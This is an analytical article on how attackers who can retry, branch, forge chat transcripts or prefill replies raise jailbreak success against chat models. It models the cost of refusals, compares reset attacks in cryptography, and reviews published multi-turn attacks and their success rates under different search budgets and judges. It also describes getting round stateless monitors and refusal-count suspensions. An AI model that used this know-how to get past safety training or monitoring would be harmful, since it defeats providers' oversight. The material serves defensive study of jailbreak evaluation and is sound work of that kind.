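# Whether safety training holds against attackers who can return to earlier points in a conversation

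## Conversation states and who can return to them

A chat model is a large language model that replies to each message a user writes in a conversation. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which it gets a reply that a judge, usually another model, classifies as harmful.

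Many such tests run each conversation once, from the first message to the last. But ordinary software often lets a user ask for another answer, go back and reword an earlier question, or open a new chat. A programmer who accesses the model through code can often rewrite what either side said. An attacker can do these things too, and they might help an attack succeed.

### The transcript as state

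*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where each w is a token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. In a chat, the software joins the user's messages and the model's replies into one text, which the model then continues. The transcript is the full list of messages that the model reads before it writes its next reply. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it.

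Between replies the model itself keeps nothing. In most chat systems, as Barry and Hines (2026) point out in *Mutable Transcripts*, the only memory is the conversation history, which the software sends to the model afresh with each question. (Some products add notes from a user's earlier chats, but those also reach the model as text.) Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks that take several turns, put this in a line of notation. With H for the transcript before turn t, q for the new message and V for the model, the reply r is a draw:

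rₜ ~ V( · | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁)

The pair (qₜ, rₜ) then becomes part of the transcript. The right-hand side has no term for the time of day, the number of earlier attempts or the replies that the user discarded. Two requests with the same transcript therefore have the same distribution of replies, even if they are sent a week apart, provided that the company has not changed the model or its settings. This makes the transcript the state of the conversation, and anyone who can resend it can return to that state.

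Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chat model to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, gives up and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits all its answers. If the user then regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues add that having the model write the object down in a hidden monologue would fix this, and many current models do write hidden reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can be passed along with the transcript. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's API sends it to the developer in encrypted form, and the developer sends it back with the other messages.

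### Why a refusal matters after the model has given it

Safety training changes these probabilities. A model trained only to predict text will continue harmful text about as readily as any other text. Developers then train it further, often on feedback from people or from a second model, until a refusal becomes the likely reply to a harmful request. The new probabilities still depend on the transcript, so a model can refuse a request at the start of a conversation and grant the same request after some other turns, or the reverse.

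An earlier refusal can affect whether a model refuses a later request. Shanahan and colleagues note that language models generally tend to "carry on in the same vein", so one refusal might make another more likely. Some evidence supports this. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites tests by Singhania and colleagues in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that opened with a refusal. That comparison is only observational, and the requests that a model refuses at once may be ones it would have refused anyway. Wei and colleagues, whom Jordan also cites, tested the effect experimentally by placing invented examples of refusals in the transcript, and attacks succeeded less often.

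In Jordan's own experiment, an earlier refusal made some models more likely to comply and others less likely. In August 2026 Jordan put 60 questions to nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, ten times each. Every question asked for one negative opinion about a class of institutions, which models often decline to give. Sometimes the question was asked on its own, and sometimes the model had first refused a more extreme version, with the refusal left in the transcript. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the questions asked on their own and 65.8% of those that followed its own refusal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Refusing an unrelated request also raised compliance on two Opus models, by 16.8 and 10.7 percentage points, and lowered it significantly on five others, by between 11.8 and 30.5 points.

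Opinion questions are very different from the requests that safety training exists for. Jordan also tried requests from public test sets that the models had sometimes refused and sometimes granted, most of which asked for something usable such as instructions or code. No model complied with these significantly more often after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often. A refusal in the transcript therefore seems to hurt an attacker who wants usable content more often than it helps. But whether it helps or hurts matters less than who controls whether it stays in the transcript, because a user who can return to the point before the refusal can keep it only when it helps.

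Developers also delete refused turns for legitimate reasons. Anthropic runs classifiers, filters separate from the model, that can cut off a reply while the model is writing it. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the developer must then remove or rephrase the offending turn or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals continue. A refusal the model writes itself arrives as normal text. Since legitimate applications routinely return to earlier states, a provider cannot treat every return as an attack.

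### What a user can do to a transcript

The example here is a harmless four-turn conversation about a weekend away. In the first turn, the user asks for three quiet seaside towns and the model names them. In the second, the user asks about trains to one of them and the model answers. In the third, the user asks which town is the dullest and the model declines to choose. In the fourth, the user asks for a packing list and the model writes it. The user's messages are u1 to u4 and the model's replies are a1 to a4, so a3 is the refusal.

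| What the user does next | What the model then reads |
|---|---|
| Adds a fifth message | u1 a1 u2 a2 u3 a3 u4 a4 u5 |
| Retries the fourth turn | u1 a1 u2 a2 u3 a3, then u4 again or a reworded u4 |
| Restarts | A first message, with nothing before it |
| Branches from the end of the second turn | u1 a1 u2 a2, then a new third message |
| Replays the first three turns from a saved copy | u1 a1 u2 a2 u3 a3, then any next message |
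| Forges the third reply | u1 a1 u2 a2 u3, then an answer that the user wrote in the model's name, then u4 |

A retry repeats or rewords the latest turn, and a restart begins the conversation again. A checkpoint is an earlier point to which the user can return, in this case the end of the second turn. A branch is a different continuation from that checkpoint. The branch here keeps the list of towns and the train times but not the refusal. A forged history is a transcript that contains altered messages or messages the model never wrote.

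If an interface doesn't let the user replace the latest turn, the user can only type the question again at the bottom. This is a retry only in a loose sense, because the old question and answer stay in the transcript and the model reads both. A replay is exact only if it includes the model's original replies as well as the user's messages. Someone who opens a new chat and retypes u1, u2 and u3 gets three newly sampled replies. The chance of returning to the same state is the product of the chances of getting a1, a2 and a3 again word for word, which is close to zero for replies longer than a few words. Retyping leads to a conversation that resembles the old one, which may or may not be good enough.

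Researchers do not all use these terms the same way. In *MT-JailBench*, a test bench for comparing multi-turn attacks, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) let the attacker advance, retry, restart or stop after each reply. Their "restart" returns to the first turn or to another earlier turn, so it covers both a restart and a branch as defined above.

After a rollback, one side knows more than the other. Petri, an auditing tool in which one model (the auditor) probes another (the target), uses this deliberately. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the target returns to the checkpoint with no trace of the abandoned branch, while the auditor remembers all of it. An attacker who keeps notes has the same advantage. In one of Petri's built-in scenarios, the auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode and is instructed to roll back liberally whenever the target declines to support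 the user's plans or sounds lukewarm. This tests whether the target still answers sensibly when asked a softer version of the same question.

### Five levels of access

The moves in the table require different kinds of control over the transcript, and one can rank attackers by which transcripts they can give the model.

1. **One conversation that can only be added to.** This is a linear interaction. The attacker chooses the next message and nothing else.
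2. **Restarts.** The attacker can also go back to the empty conversation, at the cost of everything built up since.
3. **Branches from any earlier turn.** The attacker can return to any state that the conversation has really passed through. A button that regenerates only the latest reply falls between this level and the one before.
4. **Edited or forged earlier turns.** The attacker can present states that never occurred, including replies that the model never gave.
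5. **Prefill.** The attacker also writes the start of the reply that the model is about to give.

Each level includes those before it, so someone who can send an invented history can also send the true one. Products differ in the highest level they allow users, and the higher levels often have legitimate uses. Barry and Hines built a chat program that rewrites both sides of a conversation when a user asks to change something earlier, such as a wrong year. Their 17 test users preferred it to standard chat. Barry and Hines also warn that editable transcripts could let an attacker rewrite or disguise earlier context. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface can do this without a special feature, because earlier messages in the model's name do not have to come from the model, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*.

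Prefill, like a forged history, lets the attacker write in the model's name, but it has its own level because it also lets the attacker write the start of the model's reply. Standard safety training changes the distribution almost exclusively over the first few tokens of a reply, a finding by Qi and colleagues that *ShallowDefend* (2026) takes as its starting point. The model still writes those tokens itself after a forged history, whereas a prefill supplies them. Different training can reduce this weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a common standard one by how strongly each makes a model suppress the tokens of unsafe replies. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one, which also made models more resistant to prefill attacks. Some providers block prefill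 instead. Anthropic's models up to the 4.5 generation accept a prefill, and its later ones return an error. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* has rollback on by default but prefill off, because many leading models no longer allow prefill.

A level determines which states an attacker can reach, but not how often. The search budget sets that by limiting the number of turns, retries, restarts and requests the attacker may use. Zhang and colleagues held such limits equal across five published attacks and concluded that a success rate partly measures how much search the attacker was allowed. An attacker with a thousand restarts may well do better than one with two branches, so a reported rate means little without both the level and the budget.

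Researchers who test a defence only at level 1 assume that the attacker gets one draw at each state and must continue from it. They also assume that refusals stay in the conversation, where they can influence later responses, and that suspicious messages accumulate in the transcript, where a filter can count them. Finally, they assume that the model wrote every message attributed to it and writes the first words of each response. Restarts already give the attacker fresh draws and a clean record, but lose whatever progress the conversation had made. With branches, the attacker can keep the turns that went well and discard a refusal together with the message that provoked it. How much this helps depends on how hard the good turns were to get. With forged histories and prefill, the attacker can also write messages in the model's name and the first words of its response. A defence may hold against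 all of these methods, but a level 1 score is not evidence that it does.

### Two senses of "stateless"

The word "stateless" turns up both for programming interfaces and for safety filters, and it means something different in each case.

A stateless API is a programming interface that does not store the conversation, so the client (the program on the user's side) sends the whole transcript with each request. Anthropic's API works this way by default. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also describes each request as "independent and stateless", but OpenAI offers an alternative in which the server stores the transcript and the client sends only new messages. A stored conversation can still branch, because OpenAI lets a client continue from an earlier stored reply, and two continuations can start from the same one.

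A stateless classifier is a filter that evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones. The standard monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, for example, scores the entire current context but keeps no record of it for scoring the next. A stateful monitor keeps a record across requests and uses it to evaluate new ones. That record can be a buffer of one account's past queries and replies, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, or it can span many accounts, as in the stateful system from the 2026 paper.

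A provider's API and its monitor can differ in whether they keep state. A provider with a stateless API can log every request under the customer's account and run a stateful monitor on the log, and a provider that stores every conversation can still run a filter that retains nothing between requests. Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes of what a defender observes: the current turn, the full history of one session, or several sessions taken together. They place related branches of one conversation in the last group. A request from one branch doesn't include the messages from the others. When the user in the seaside example goes back to the end of the second turn, the request contains u1, a1, u2, a2 and a new message, so even a classifier that reads all of it sees no refusals. To detect that this is the fifth attempt from the same checkpoint, the provider has to keep the earlier requests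 and recognise that they share an opening.

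## Calculating what a checkpoint is worth to an attacker

A simple model illustrates how much an attacker might gain from returning to an earlier turn, though it does not describe any real attack. Suppose an attack needs n favorable replies in a row. At each turn the chat model gives a favorable reply with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and any other reply counts as a refusal. Each message the attacker sends is one request.

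### The cost of a refusal

In a linear interaction where the first refusal ends the attempt, the attack succeeds with probability pⁿ. With n = 5 and p = 0.2, this is 0.00032, or one conversation in 3,125.

An attacker who restarts after every refusal is waiting for n successes in a row. This is a standard problem in probability, for which Drekic and Spivey (2021), in *On the Number of Trials Needed to Obtain k Consecutive Successes*, derive the full distribution. The average needs only a short argument. Let Eₖ be the average number of requests it takes to get k good replies in a row. The attacker first has to get k − 1 in a row and then sends one more request. With probability 1 − p the reply is a refusal, and the attacker has to begin again:

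Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₖ

Since E₀ = 0, solving this for n turns gives

Eₙ = (p⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.2, attacks of one to five turns take an average of 5, 30, 155, 780 and 3,905 requests, respectively. Each further turn multiplies that average by about five, because an attacker who is refused at the fifth turn, for example, also loses the four good replies before it.

When a request is refused, an attacker who can return to the last good turn loses only that request. A single success takes 1/p tries on average, as Cut the Knot's *Number of Trials to First Success* derives, so n successes take an average of n/p. The five-turn attack therefore takes 25 requests on average, and each further turn adds five.

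The gap is about as wide when the attacker has a fixed search budget. Within 25 requests, the attacker with checkpoints has a 58% chance of getting the five good replies it needs, in any positions. The attacker with restarts needs five good replies in a row. A formula in MathWorld's *Run* gives the expected number of such runs as 0.00032 × (1 + 20 × 0.8), or 0.0054. Two separate runs are so unlikely that the chance of getting at least one is also about 0.5%.

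When the chat model gives the attacker a good reply nine times in ten, almost none of this advantage remains.

| Five-turn attack | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in one linear conversation | 0.032% | 59% |
| Average requests with restarts | 3,905 | 6.9 |
| Average requests with checkpoints | 25 | 5.6 |

Checkpoints save an attacker from repeating earlier turns after a refusal, and at p = 0.9 there are few refusals. They also save less when the attack is short. A two-turn attack with p = 0.2 takes 30 requests with restarts and 10 with checkpoints. Branching could therefore make little difference in an experiment on a model that nearly always complies, but matter a great deal against a model that usually refuses.

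### Suspending an account at its third refusal

Suppose the provider now counts each account's refusals across all branches and suspends the account at the third.

The attacker with checkpoints now has to collect five good replies with at most two refusals. The last reply must be a good one, and the refusals can fall anywhere before it, which gives 1 possible order with no refusals, 5 with one and 15 with two. The chance of success on one account is therefore

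0.2⁵ × (1 + 5 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.8²) = 0.00032 × 14.6 ≈ 0.47%

If the attacker has to start from nothing on each new account, the attack takes 1/0.00467, or about 214 accounts, on average.

The attacker with restarts does even worse. *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, proves in an appendix that the number of failures before the first run of k successes follows a geometric distribution with parameter pᵏ. Each refusal therefore ends an attempt that had a 0.032% chance of success. An account allows three attempts, so its chance of success is about 0.096%, and the attack takes about 1,042 accounts. The total number of requests stays at 3,905, because this attacker loses no more progress by switching accounts than by starting a new conversation.

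This changes if the attacker can save the transcript from a suspended account and continue it on another. The attacker gets four refusals on average for each good reply, so five good replies come with an average of 20 refusals. The provider suspends an account after three refusals, so about seven accounts are enough.

| Attacker, with p = 0.2 and suspension at the third refusal | Average accounts | Average requests |
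|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 1,042 | 3,905 |
| Checkpoints that stay with the account | 214 | 801 |
| Checkpoints that can move to a new account | 7 | 25 |

The limit works mainly by destroying the attacker's progress. If checkpoints are tied to an account, a suspension erases every good reply so far, and the attacker has to complete the whole attack on one account with at most two refusals, when it usually meets 20. If checkpoints can be moved between accounts, the attacker only has to open another account and continue. With a stateless API, the client already holds the whole transcript, so the attacker can reuse it on a new account unless some part of it, such as the model's hidden reasoning, works only on the account that produced it.

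A limit this strict would also catch ordinary users. A user who is refused once in every hundred requests would reach the third refusal after about 300 requests. The limit would also do little against an attack that usually works. At p = 0.9, the attacker with checkpoints succeeds on 97% of accounts.

### Testing the assumptions

In this model, a linear conversation ends at the first refusal, but a real attacker can ask again in the same conversation. If earlier refusals had no effect on later replies, the attack would take 25 requests whether the attacker asked again or went back to a checkpoint. If the first refusal halved p for the rest of the conversation, asking again would take about 49 requests. Jordan's experiments showed that the effect differs between language models, so a checkpoint is worth more against one that tends to keep refusing once it has refused.

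The model also assumes that every retry has the same chance of success. But a 20% success rate over a set of requests could also mean that the chat model always grants one request in five and always refuses the rest, in which case retries are useless. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how close real models come to this by sending 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choice is. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, only 18% to 28% of the requests ever changed label, and the models refused most requests every time. In one model, the variation was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, where 89% of requests were unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with 22% for hacking and none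 for self-harm.

However, twenty refusals in a row do not show that p is zero. A request with a 14% chance of success on each try would still fail all 20 tries about 5% of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times to Llama 2-7B, an old open model, with no jailbreak or rewording. By their strictest test for harmful content, no request succeeded on a single try, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries. The true figure may be lower, because some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic, and picking the best of 100 replies gives the judge 100 chances to make a mistake.

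Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predicted the result of 1,000 tries from the first 100. They assumed that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and their predictions missed the real success rates by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method takes each request's success rate in the first 100 tries as its true p. It therefore assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed, and its average error was 12 points. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, it predicted 77% when the real figure was 93%. Under the Beta distribution, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α is a parameter of the curve, much more slowly than the (1 − p)^N of a fixed p.

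Feng and colleagues often found α below 1. For such a curve, the average of 1/p is infinite because a few requests with p very close to zero dominate it. This means n/p does not describe a typical attack. Some steps would succeed within a few tries, while others would use up any budget without succeeding.

Some refusals do hold through thousands of tries. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that sends randomly altered copies of a request. Against one version of Llama 2-7B with extra safety training, the attack succeeded on 56.9% of requests within 3,600 tries and on 58.0% within 7,200. Like the experiments of Larsen, Nguyen and Feng, this one used single messages, so none of them measured p at a checkpoint deep in a conversation.

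When every retry is refused, the attacker has reached a dead end and has to go back further. Suppose each of the four good replies before the last has a 20% chance of leading to a dead end. An attacker who can only retry the latest turn will avoid all four with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, and more retries can't raise this. An attacker who can branch from any earlier turn can escape a dead end, but has to decide how many refusals to accept before going back. If each try from a usable state has a 20% chance of success, giving up after ten refusals would abandon about 11% of usable states (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107).

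The attacker must also be able to recognise a good turn to know when to return to it. A refusal is usually easy to spot, but a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a judge model assessed the content. In 31 of 50 final replies, one model merely translated the request back into English. An attacker who mistook such replies for progress would save checkpoints that didn't help the attack. An attacker who could tell good replies from bad only at the end of a conversation wouldn't know which turn to return to, and would need 5 × 3,125 = 15,625 requests with restarts.

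Finally, some attacks fit in one message. In that case n = 1 and both formulas give 1/p, so a checkpoint gives the attacker no advantage over opening a new chat. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that a fixed p may not describe an attacker who adapts. An attacker who remembers what failed on abandoned branches may choose better messages on the next one, so p could rise from one try to the next. A calculation with a fixed p would then underestimate the value of checkpoints.

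### One return can reveal a secret key

In cryptography, an attacker sometimes needs to go back only once. In the Schnorr identification scheme, a prover shows a verifier that it knows a secret number without revealing it. The version here follows *Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* (Hao, 2017), except that the prover adds two terms where Hao subtracts one from the other. This changes the answers but not the argument.

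Arithmetic on the secret is modulo a prime q, so only the remainder after division by q counts. Real values of q are typically 224 to 256 bits long, but this example uses q = 11. The prover's secret is a = 7. Its public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by a second prime, 23. Anyone can work back from 13 to 7 with numbers this small, but the scheme's security depends on this being infeasible at real sizes. A run has three steps.

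1. The prover draws a random value v = 3 and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c = 2.
3. The prover answers with v + ca = 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11.

The verifier then checks that 2⁶ and 8 × 13² leave the same remainder modulo 23. Both leave 18, so the answer is right. The answer 6 doesn't reveal the secret, because 6 = v + 2a has two unknowns and every possible a fits some v. Running the protocol again doesn't reveal it either, because the prover draws a new v, which adds another unknown.

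Now suppose the attacker plays the verifier and can return the prover to the point just after step 1. The prover still holds v = 3. The attacker sends the challenge 5 and receives 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. The two answers share the same v, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

5 − 6 = (5 − 2)a, so 3a = −1 = 10 modulo 11

The only solution from 0 to 10 is a = 7, since 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 10. The attacker now has the secret and can impersonate the prover. The attack doesn't depend on luck, and it works as well with 256-bit numbers. Hao warns that the same leak can happen without a return to an earlier point if a faulty random number generator produces the same v twice.

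In *Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks* (2001), Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues explained how an attacker who has a smart card could return it to an earlier state by cutting the power, even if they can't read its memory. They also showed that the weakness is general, because cryptographers define a "proof of knowledge" by the existence of a procedure that extracts the secret from the prover by resetting it. An attacker who can reset the real device can run that procedure. Protocols of this kind are still in use, and Orrù and Yun are drafting a common specification for them in *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (2025).

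Some protocols take an attacker many returns to break. *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues, 2000) discusses a protocol for proving that the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. In each run the prover shuffles the colours, seals the colour of each point, and reveals the colours of two linked points chosen by the verifier. A prover reset to the same randomness seals the same colouring every time, so an attacker acting as the verifier can uncover it piece by piece, in a number of runs proportional to the number of points.

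### Making a return worthless

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Formally, revealing nothing else means that for every efficient attacker there is an efficient program, called a simulator, that never interacts with the prover but whose output no efficient test can distinguish from what the attacker gets from the real conversation. Canetti and colleagues require this to hold even when the attacker can run the prover many times with the same random values and return it to any point of an earlier run. They proved that such protocols exist under standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

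Bellare and colleagues set a narrower goal for identification. An attacker with limited computing time must have only a negligible chance of passing as the prover, even after resetting the prover as often as it likes. One of their methods, which builds on the work of Canetti and colleagues, repairs schemes like Schnorr's with two changes. The verifier first commits to its challenge by sending a value that fixes the challenge without revealing it. The prover then computes its random value from that commitment with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function that always gives the same output for the same input but whose outputs look random.

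In the worked example, the attacker would commit to the challenge 2 and the prover would compute, say, v = 3. If the attacker went back and sent the challenge 5, it would not match the commitment, and the prover would not answer. If the attacker went back to the start and committed to 5, the prover would compute a different value, say 9, and answer 9 + 35 = 44, which is 0 modulo 11. The attacker would then have two equations with three unknowns, so going back would reveal no more than starting a new run.

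Another of their methods removes the prover's randomness. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover signs it with a deterministic, stateless signature scheme. An attacker who resets the prover can get signatures on challenges they choose, but a secure signature scheme already withstands that. Bellare and colleagues proved that the attacker's chance of success is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the number of queries divided by the number of possible challenges. For a million queries and a 128-bit challenge, the second term is about 3 × 10⁻³³.

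### What does not carry over to chat models

Bellare and colleagues treat each message in a protocol as a function of a party's keys, its random values and the conversation so far. They model a reset as the freedom to query any earlier part of a conversation. A chat model's reply depends on the transcript in much the same way, and a stateless API gives the client the same freedom, but the remedies for resets in protocols are much harder to apply to chat models.

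In Schnorr's scheme the secret leaks because the prover answers two challenges with the same random value. A chat model normally draws new random values for each reply, so an attacker can retry in the hope of a better draw. A provider could compute those values from the transcript, much as the repaired protocol computes v, so that identical requests always got identical replies. This would stop the unchanged retries that Nguyen and colleagues tested, but an attacker could still get a new draw by altering one word. Even exact repetition is hard to achieve. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests changed label across seeds at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable token. Larsen attributes this to small differences in hardware rounding and to inconsistency in the judge.

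Commitments don't work for a conversation either. A verifier can choose its challenge before the protocol starts because the challenge is a random number. But someone chatting with a model chooses each question after reading the last reply, and making users commit to all their questions in advance would prevent them from responding to what the model says.

Canetti and colleagues also describe a prover with no memory that receives the full transcript with every message, as a model behind a stateless API does. It recomputes each of its earlier messages and rejects the transcript if one doesn't match. This works because the prover's random values are fixed. A chat model that samples its replies cannot check a history this way, since it could have written many different replies to the same message.

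The largest difference is in what a defender can prove. Bellare and colleagues could define exactly what counts as a successful impersonation and tie its probability to a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. No such definition exists for a harmful reply, and a refusal rate measured on a sample of requests does not prove how the model will respond to the next one. Chat providers have one advantage over the designers of smart cards, who had to assume that the device could not reliably remember anything between uses. A provider's servers can record every branch, which is necessary for enforcing a limit on refusals.

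## Five multi-turn attacks with large and small search budgets

The worked example assumed a known chance of success at each turn. In a May 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tested how much real attacks depend on search by running five published multi-turn attacks with both a large and a small search budget. Three of the attacks were much less successful with the small budget, and the other two hardly changed. But the small budget removed several things at once, so the results are better evidence about the value of search in general than about the value of returning to an earlier turn.

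### The attacks and what they do after a failure

In each test, an attacker model writes messages to a target model, and a judge model scores the replies. Zhang and colleagues took 159 goals from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful tasks, which its makers call behaviours.

Every attack is divided into the same five components. The strategy is the general plan, the generator writes each new message, and the refiner rewrites a message that has failed. The evaluation function determines whether a reply counts as a success. The flow controller selects the next move after each reply.

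The five attacks are:

- Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It opens with harmless questions and escalates gradually, building on the model's own replies.
- Chain of Attack, from the paper of that name by Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024). It plans a series of messages that come steadily closer to the harmful goal and revises them along the way.
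- Foot-in-the-Door, from *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025). It asks for slightly more at each turn, like a salesperson who starts with a small favour.
- ActorBreaker, from *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024). It approaches a harmful subject through people and things connected with it.
- X-Teaming, from the paper of that name by Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025). Several models share the work of planning, writing and scoring.

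They respond to failure in different ways.

| Attack | After a failed turn | After a failed conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Retries | Stops |
| Chain of Attack | Retries or goes back a turn | Continues until the budget runs out |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Retries, sometimes with a smaller step | Stops |
| ActorBreaker | Retries | Restarts from a different angle |
| X-Teaming | Retries | Restarts with a different plan |

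Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand, with at most four attempts at each task. When a model refused, they usually edited the question and resent it with the editing feature in ChatGPT or Gemini. If the interface had no such feature, they started a new chat. They succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of system and task, although in two of these a filter hid the result from the user.

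Their automated version does the same thing through an API. It deletes a refused question from the target's transcript but keeps it in the attacker's own notes, marked as refused. It can do this up to ten times per conversation. On 50 tasks, conversations with GPT-4 succeeded 56.2% of the time on average, and ten separate conversations produced at least one success on 49 of the 50. Restarting accounts for the difference. The 56.2% already includes the effect of deleting refusals, so it doesn't measure how much the deletions helped.

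Chain of Attack is the only one of the five that can go back past the latest turn without starting again. It does so when the conversation seems to be leading away from the goal. Yang and colleagues tested versions with and without feedback from the target's replies on 50 tasks. Feedback raised the success rate from 28% to 68% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 4% to 28% against Llama 2-7B. However, the feedback guides both the rewriting of messages and the choice between advancing, retrying and going back, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of going back either.

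### Fifty requests and ten

With the large budget, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 50 requests to the target for each behaviour and kept each attack close to its published design. With the small budget, they allowed ten requests, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Conversations had at most five turns in both cases, so an attack that needed all five turns could have only five failed requests with the small budget.

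These are the success rates against OpenAI's GPT-5, as scored by each attack's own judge:

| Attack on GPT-5 | Up to 50 requests | Up to 10 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |

Results were similar on the other three targets, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models. Averaged over all four targets, success rates fell by 29 percentage points for ActorBreaker, 23 for X-Teaming, 20 for Chain of Attack and four for Foot-in-the-Door, while Crescendo's rose by about one. With 159 behaviours, chance could move any single rate by six to eight points in either direction, so the small changes for Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door on GPT-5 may be due to chance.

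Chain of Attack lost 35 points against GPT-5 but only 12 against GPT-4o, which complied more often. This is consistent with the earlier formulas, in which search helps most against a model that usually refuses. ActorBreaker fits less well because it lost more points against GPT-4o than against GPT-5, though it lost more than half of its successes against both.

The two budgets differ in too many ways to show that these losses come from losing the ability to go back. The small budget cuts the total number of requests by four fifths but still allows retries. It also reduces the number of plans an attack can prepare, from ten to one for X-Teaming and from five to one for ActorBreaker. Both attacks restart when a plan fails, so they lost their restarts and most of their requests at the same time.

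Chain of Attack would be the most informative case, but it is unclear whether it could still go back to earlier points in the conversation with the small budget. Zhang and colleagues use "restart" broadly, so their ban on restarts may have covered going back, but their detailed settings for the attack do not mention this. Even if going back was banned, the attack also had fewer requests, and either change could have caused the loss.

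Crescendo gives a cleaner result about retries because its two settings differ only in the total number of requests and in the number of retries per turn, which falls from ten to three. These changes made no measurable difference on any of the four targets. With 50 requests available, Crescendo still failed on about three quarters of the behaviours against GPT-5. Perhaps those conversations had reached dead ends, which Crescendo's flow controller cannot back out of.

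### How much depends on the judge

Zhang and colleagues then scored the replies again and counted a success only if three judges agreed. Two of these judges give a yes-or-no verdict and come from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door. The third, from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, uses a five-point scale. The success rates against GPT-5 fell sharply for some attacks:

| Attack on GPT-5, three judges agreeing | Up to 50 requests | Up to 10 requests |
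|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Chain of Attack | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Crescendo | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 12.0% | 7.6% |

Applying the strict standard to the same GPT-5 responses lowers Chain of Attack's success rate with the large budget from 81.1% to 20.8% and moves Foot-in-the-Door from second place to last. On the other three targets, Crescendo, one of the simplest of the five attacks, had the highest success rate under the small budget and the strict standard.

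The choice of judge also changes how large the budget effect appears. For Chain of Attack, the difference between the two budgets is 35 points under the lenient judge and fewer than ten under the stricter one. The proportional effect is about the same, since under either judge the attack keeps a little over half of its successes when the budget drops from large to small.

Requiring three judges to agree makes the test stricter but not necessarily more accurate, because all three are GPT-4o with different instructions and could share the same mistakes. Rescoring replies after the attack is also a problem, because an attack stops when its own judge accepts a reply. If that judge is lenient, the attack may stop at a weak reply with most of its search budget unused, and the stricter judges then record a failure. Chain of Attack might have done better than 20.8% if a strict judge had guided it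 from the start.

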